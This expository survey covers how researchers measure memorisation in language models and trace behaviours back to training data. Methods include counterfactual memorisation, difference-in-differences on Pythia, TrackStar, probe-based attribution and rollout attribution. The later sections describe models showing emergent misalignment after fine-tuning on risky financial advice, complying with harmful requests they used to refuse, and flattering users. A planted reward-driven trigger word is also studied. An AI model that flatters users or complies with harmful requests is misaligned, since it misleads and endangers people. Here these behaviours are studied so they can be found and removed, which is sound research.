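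In "Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models", Zhang and colleagues studied news articles (RealNews), general web pages (C4) and English Wikipedia. For each collection, they took about two million documents and trained 400 models of 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of the documents, so about 100 models had seen any given document and 300 had not. Far fewer models would have been enough to rank the documents by memorisation, since rankings from separate sets of 96 models agreed closely. This is probably because a language model makes many predictions per document, which can be averaged, whereas an image classifier gives one right or wrong answer per image.

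The documents with the highest scores mostly had unusual formats, such as all capitals, tables, lists or a mix of languages. A news item all in capitals scored 0.65 and a soup recipe 0.58. Reports of specific events came next, including one about a suspended school pupil that scored 0.28. Articles that a website had generated from a template, with only the company name and prices changed, scored about 0.04. The hardest documents also scored low, because the models could not learn them even after 60 passes through the data.

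Training for 60 passes makes the memorisation scores much higher than ordinary training would. Accuracy on new text started to fall after about five passes, while memorisation kept growing. By the end, the models predicted 47.6% of tokens correctly in the news articles they had trained on and 31.1% in new ones. The average score must be close to the difference, about 0.165, by the same argument that links Feldman's memorisation score to training and test accuracy. Since accuracy on new text was falling, most of this memorisation did not help the models on balance.

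### Why verbatim repetition is a different measure

Many studies of language models instead count a passage as memorised if the model, given its opening words, continues it exactly as in the original. Such copying matters for copyright and privacy, but it doesn't show that the model depends on any one document. A model can reproduce a common software licence because thousands of documents contain it, and removing one of them would not change that.

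Texts with many near duplicates tend to get low counterfactual memorisation scores. Among the roughly 38,000 news articles with at least one near duplicate, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.39 between the score and the number of near duplicates. However, a model is more likely to reproduce a text word for word when its training data contains more copies of that text.

The subset size determines how quickly the score falls as the number of copies rises. If a model can predict a passage only after training on at least one copy, each of two copies scores 0.75 times the full effect when the subsets are random quarters of the data, compared with 0.30 times for Feldman and Zhang's 70% subsets. With ten copies, each scores 0.75⁹, or about 0.08, times the full effect using the quarter subsets. Smaller subsets therefore make it easier to notice a passage that appears only a few times.

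Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, show that the two measures agree if we assume the model could not have produced the passage without training on it. This assumption is reasonable for a long, complex string but fails for a short or predictable one, which the model may repeat exactly only because it is easy to guess. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) also starts from counterfactual memorisation, so the definition remains in use.

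### Estimating memorisation from one training run

Zhang and colleagues' score averages over many models, whereas Lesci and colleagues wanted to know how much one model had memorised. They used *difference-in-differences*, a method economists use to estimate a policy's effect by comparing the change in a region that adopted it with the change over the same period in a region that did not. Here the "policy" is training on a batch of passages, and passages held out of training provide the comparison.

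Write Y(c, g) for the average log-probability that the checkpoint at step c gives to the passages in batch g, which the model trained on at step g. Then

memorisation of batch g at step c = [Y(c, g) − Y(g − 1, g)] − [Y(c, held out) − Y(g − 1, held out)]

Suppose the average log-probability of the batch rises from −6,000 just before the model trains on it to −5,900 at a later checkpoint, while that of the held-out passages rises from −6,100 to −6,040. The held-out passages gained 60 from the model's general improvement and the batch gained 100, so training on the batch accounts for the extra 40. Comparing the two groups only at the later checkpoint would give 140, because the batch was easier to predict from the start.

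The estimate assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that without training on the batch, the batch's average log-probability would have changed by the same amount as that of the held-out passages. Random shuffling makes this plausible. The assumption would fail if engineers had sorted the data by topic. After training on a batch of code, the model would train on more code and keep improving on that batch faster than on a mixed held-out set, and the formula would count this as memorisation. The method also assumes that training on a batch has no effect before it happens, which is much less demanding.

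Lesci and colleagues applied the method to Pythia, a family of public models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Its developers released the order of the training data and checkpoints saved every 1,000 steps. All the models trained on the same deduplicated text. Lesci and colleagues sampled 100 passages from every 1,000 batches, along with 2,000 held-out passages, and looked mainly at the first pass through the data.

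Training on a batch had the largest immediate effect early in the run, and this effect followed the learning rate. Much of it had faded by the end of the first pass, when the estimates for many batches were too small to distinguish from zero and the most recent batches were the most memorised. Lesci and colleagues suggest that large steps store new text strongly but also overwrite old text, while the small steps near the end do less of both. Wang and colleagues' influence estimates for one of the Pythia models also rose towards the end of training.

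Larger models memorised more and for longer. The smallest showed no lasting memorisation, but the pattern over time in the 410-million-parameter model was a good predictor of the pattern in the 12-billion-parameter model. An earlier study of Pythia had found that a passage's position in training made no difference to memorisation. Lesci and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different measures and statistics. If they are right, developers who need to train on text they don't want the model to retain should put it early in the run.

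The method gives only averages, so it cannot find individual passages that a model has memorised. When a sample of 100 passages represents about a million, it will usually contain no examples of a kind of text that makes up one passage in 10,000.

### TrackStar, an influence function for pre-training

To rank individual passages in one run, researchers have gone back to gradients. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, introduced TrackStar and applied it to a model with 8 billion parameters. The model had trained twice on the English part of C4, which contains 365 million passages and 160 billion tokens. TrackStar uses only the final checkpoint. It turns the gradient of each passage into a shorter vector

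G(z) = R^(−1/2) P (∇L(z, θ) / √V)

and scores a training passage z against a query z′ by the cosine of the angle between G(z) and G(z′).

The optimiser correction divides each gradient by the square root of V, the optimiser's running average of each parameter's squared gradient. This stops the parameters with the largest gradients from dominating the comparison. LESS makes a similar adjustment for Adam.

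P is a random projection that shortens the gradient to 65,536 numbers. The stored vectors for C4 still take up 87 terabytes, but they only need to be computed once and can be reused for every new query.

**Hessian approximation.** R records which directions are common among the projected gradients, much like the matrix in TRAK. Each of the two vectors carries R^(−1/2), so their product contains R⁻¹, which gives less weight to those directions. Chang and colleagues build R from two sources:

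R = λR(queries) + (1 − λ)R(training passages)

Their queries about any one type of fact share a template, such as "is located in the following country". Without the first term, the top results included many passages that merely resembled the template. They set λ to 0.99 for C4, mostly because the gradients of its long passages are large and would otherwise outweigh those of the queries.

Taking the cosine between gradients scales each one to unit length, which stops long or badly predicted passages from scoring higher just because their gradients are large. The normalised versions of TracIn do the same.

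### Stating a fact and teaching it

Chang and colleagues tested TrackStar on 5,415 facts, each with a prompt such as "Carleton College is located in the following country". They compared it with BM25, a standard search formula that matches words, and Gecko, a model that matches texts by meaning, neither of which uses the language model being studied.

In one test, another language model judged whether any of the top ten passages stated the fact. The other test, called *tail-patching*, measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose after the finished model was trained for a single step on one of the retrieved passages. The table shows the results for all of C4. The plain gradient product includes the optimiser correction but not the matrix R or division by length.

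| Method | Facts stated in the top ten passages | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54 points |
| Plain gradient product | 1.5% | 0.04 points |
| Gradient cosine | 39.3% | 1.95 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

Word search is much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state a fact, but training on TrackStar's passages raises the answer's probability more than twice as much as training on word search's passages. In a second experiment, the methods searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences. One training step on the sentences TrackStar retrieved raised the probability by 0.90 points, compared with 0.52 for a sentence known to state the fact.

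A passage can make an answer more likely without stating the fact. About 62% of TrackStar's passages contain at least part of the answer's name, and these may simply make the model more likely to produce that name. Others provide indirect evidence. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam. Some results were noise, such as a page that repeated the word "English" dozens of times and so had a large gradient towards that word.

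Training on a passage that states the fact may also do little to raise the probability the model gives the answer. If that probability is already 0.95, another step can add at most 0.05, even if the model learned the fact from that passage.

Tail-patching therefore measures what the finished model would learn from a passage, which may differ from what the model learned from it during training. It also favours gradient methods, because a product of gradients at the final checkpoint estimates the effect of one more training step. By that reasoning the plain product should have done best, but its result was near zero, which surprised Chang and colleagues. They conclude that the corrections remove noise. Retraining would be a more independent test, but it would have taken them too much compute at this scale, and TrackStar's predictions were weak in Quirke and colleagues' small retraining experiment.

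Attribution methods that work on small collections can fail on large ones. Chang and colleagues scored methods by mean reciprocal rank, the average of one divided by the rank of the first passage that states the fact. TRAK scored 0.401 with 300 wrong candidates per fact, but 0.001 with all 19.6 million sentences. Much of the drop came from TRAK's output function and the fact that it doesn't scale gradients to unit length.

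### Tracing behaviour instead of facts

People who debug a language model often want to know why it flatters users or follows dangerous instructions, but no single correct sentence represents such a behaviour. Quirke and colleagues instead have the model write several answers to a prompt and use a second model to score how strongly each answer shows the behaviour. The query is the sum of the answers' gradients, each weighted by the answer's score minus the group average. If four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the weights are 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25.

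Louis Jaburi and colleagues used this method in 2025 to study *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned on narrowly harmful examples, such as risky financial advice, starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. According to Quirke and colleagues, removing the examples flagged by this method reduced the misalignment as much as removing those flagged by WildGuard, a leading classifier of harmful text, and sometimes more. In *Concept Influence* (2026), Kowal, Paulo and colleagues also object to explaining one test example at a time, because the results can reflect shared syntax. They use interpretability methods to trace a concept instead.

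Other researchers compare the model's internal activations, which takes less computation than comparing gradients. In *In-the-Wild Model Organisms*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) studied the stage of training in which OLMo 2, an open language model, learned from pairs of better and worse answers. The model had started to comply with certain harmful requests that it used to refuse. Xiao and Aranguri ranked the training pairs by how closely each pair's difference in activations matched the difference for this behaviour. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, the company's own account of this work, reports that retraining without the flagged pairs significantly reduced the behaviour.

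Removing the training examples that an attribution method ranks highest for a behaviour doesn't always reduce that behaviour, even when it looks easy to trace. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 on 25,000 examples and looked at seven behaviours, including bold type, a liberal lean and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they removed the highest-ranked 10% or 25% of examples and retrained the model. This was clearly better than removing examples at random only for refusal. About 0.2% of the examples contained phrases like "your feelings are valid", but removing the highest-ranked 10% did not make the model use such phrases less often.

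The researchers' methods did better when they mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations and removed half of the combined set. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained on the model's activations.

| Method for choosing 6,000 examples to remove | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
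| EK-FAC influence function | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Similar activations | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Language model that reads each example | 5,837 | 0.00% |

The influence function did barely better than chance. A language model that read the examples did best, which is unsurprising because the harmful examples were easy to recognise by reading them. The activation method removed fewer risky examples than the influence function but left half as much misalignment, so either some risky examples do more harm than others or the results vary a lot between training runs.

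Rosser and Lee suspect that OLMo 3 had already learned most of the seven behaviours before fine-tuning, as part of how an assistant behaves, and that almost any fine-tuning brings them out. Training on coding problems alone made the model show nearly all of them, though not refusal. If so, no small set of examples in the fine-tuning data is responsible for these behaviours. Their evidence comes from a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute and only 1% of the original data, so a full run might behave differently.

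### Tracing a part of the network

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, ask which training data formed a particular component of a model. They replace the test loss in the influence function with a measure of how well the component does its job, and compute the gradients and Hessian only for that component's parameters. Their main example is the *induction head*, a component that continues repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier in a text and "A" appears again, the head raises the probability of "B".

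In Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, they scored the influence of all the data from the period in which these heads form, then repeated that part of training while ignoring or duplicating the most influential examples, up to 10% of the total. Ignoring them delayed the heads, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. Doing the same with random examples had hardly any effect. The influential examples contained a lot of repetition, as in XML, LaTeX, database rows and meaningless strings of repeated letters.

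Chen and colleagues found that the heads eventually reached about the same strength either way. The heads began to form even when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the examples during training. The high-scoring examples thus affect how soon the heads appear, but the ability can come from almost any text. An attribution score measured at one moment would not show this distinction. For models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, the researchers inspected the top examples but did not have enough compute to retrain.

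### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own training data. It writes several answers, called *rollouts*, to each prompt, a reward function scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested whether attribution can find the rollouts behind a behaviour whose cause is known. Nautiyal trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". After a short warm-up on ten examples, he gave extra reward to some rollouts containing QZXBT during the first 200 of 1,000 steps.

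The bonus causes the behaviour. In a similar earlier experiment, leaving out the boosted rollouts reduced the share of the model's test answers containing QZXBT by 15 to 35 percentage points, depending on the seed. Leaving out the same number of other rollouts made no difference.

At first, attribution seemed to succeed. Cosine similarity, TracInCP and a version of TRAK all reached a precision of about 0.4 in picking out the boosted rollouts, compared with 0.09 by chance. But ranking by gradient length alone, without reference to QZXBT, did about as well. The training algorithm, GRPO, explains why. It replaces each reward with

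(reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group

If all four rollouts for a prompt get the same reward, the numerator of every advantage is zero and the group adds nothing to the gradient. If one of them also gets a bonus of 8, its advantage is about 1.73 and the others' are about −0.58. The bonus creates large gradients, so any method that favours large gradients will find the steps where the bonus applied.

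Finding those steps is not enough to find the boosted rollouts, because each step's single stored gradient combined them with ordinary ones. Among the early steps that changed the model, every method was within 0.03 of chance. Nautiyal then computed a separate gradient for each rollout and measured how often a method ranked a rollout containing QZXBT above one from the same group without it, after adjusting for each text's fluency under the model (chance is 0.5).

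| Ranking | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the gradient | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Length of the gradient | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.74 |

The direction score for the same seed 1 model fell from 0.62 to 0.53 on a new set of rollouts, so even the result for a single model is unreliable. The experiment used newly generated rollouts because the training logs had not kept the original text. It therefore tests whether gradients can be used to recognise the behaviour, which is easier than finding the training data that produced it.

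The gradients of the QZXBT tokens themselves pointed towards the behaviour with all three seeds, with cosines of 0.11 to 0.30. Scoring individual tokens may work better than scoring the whole answer, because the few relevant tokens have little weight in the whole answer's gradient. Quirke and colleagues did this successfully in their biosecurity test, but they used supervised fine-tuning and the much more exact MAGIC, so their result supports the idea only indirectly. Nautiyal's planted word is also an easy case. He cites Camila Blank and colleagues' finding that sycophancy is spread so widely through preference data that a probe cannot filter it out without removing much of the dataset.

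### Rare facts and rare passages

Feldman argues that memorising a rare passage should help a model with new passages of the same kind. Zhang and colleagues looked for examples of this by using their 400 models to estimate the influence of each training document on each validation document. Most validation documents did not depend on any single training document. Where the influence was strong, the two texts were nearly always copies. A pair with an influence of 0.38 was the same article at two web addresses, and a pair with an influence of 0.12 was a news agency story on two sites. In a pair with an influence of 0.07, two reporters had described the same ice hockey match in similar words.

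The text results support Feldman's hypothesis less strongly than the image experiments did. Near duplicates explain at most about half of the effect on CIFAR-100, but they account for most of the high-influence pairs in text. The most memorised documents, with memorisation scores above 0.4, also had less influence on other texts than moderately memorised ones did. Many of them were badly formatted and contained little that a model could usefully learn, but the validation set may also have been too small to contain similar texts.

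Chang and colleagues tested TrackStar on facts grouped by the number of C4 passages that mention both the subject and the answer. For facts with 100 to 1,000 such passages, nearly 40% of TrackStar's top results stated the fact. For rarer facts, more of the results matched only part of a name. For example, the model correctly gave Addis Ababa as the place where Alemayehu Shumye died, but TrackStar's top passage was about an American professor whose first name is Alemayehu. The model may have inferred the city from Shumye's Ethiopian name alone.

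Part of this trend is arithmetic, since if only three passages state a fact, they can fill at most three of the top ten places. A fairer test would count how many of the available passages TrackStar finds. The share of results that state the fact also drops for the most common facts, which appear in more than 10,000 passages, perhaps because the model learned them so early that their gradients have almost vanished.

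In *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how unusual questions affect a model. They gave a 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model ordinary problems and unusual versions of them, such as ones with longer numbers or binary notation. Accuracy fell from 82.0% to 25.6% on applied maths and from 43.1% to 19.2% on counting. On the unusual problems, the model had a stronger tendency to prefer the next tokens that most often followed or accompanied the same context in its training data, and this tendency more often led to mistakes.

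Here "memorisation" means falling back on common phrases, which is almost the opposite of depending on one rare document. The measure is also a correlation with word counts, so it cannot show that particular passages caused an error. Binary arithmetic may be harder for reasons other than rarity.

None of these experiments shows how a frontier model depends on individual rare passages. Zhang and colleagues' models and datasets were orders of magnitude smaller than those of GPT-3, released in 2020. Lesci and colleagues studied models with up to 12 billion parameters but measured only averages, and Chang and colleagues ranked individual passages for an 8-billion-parameter model without checking any of them by retraining. A direct test would be to remove the few passages that contain a rare fact, repeat the pre-training and check whether the model can still answer questions about it.
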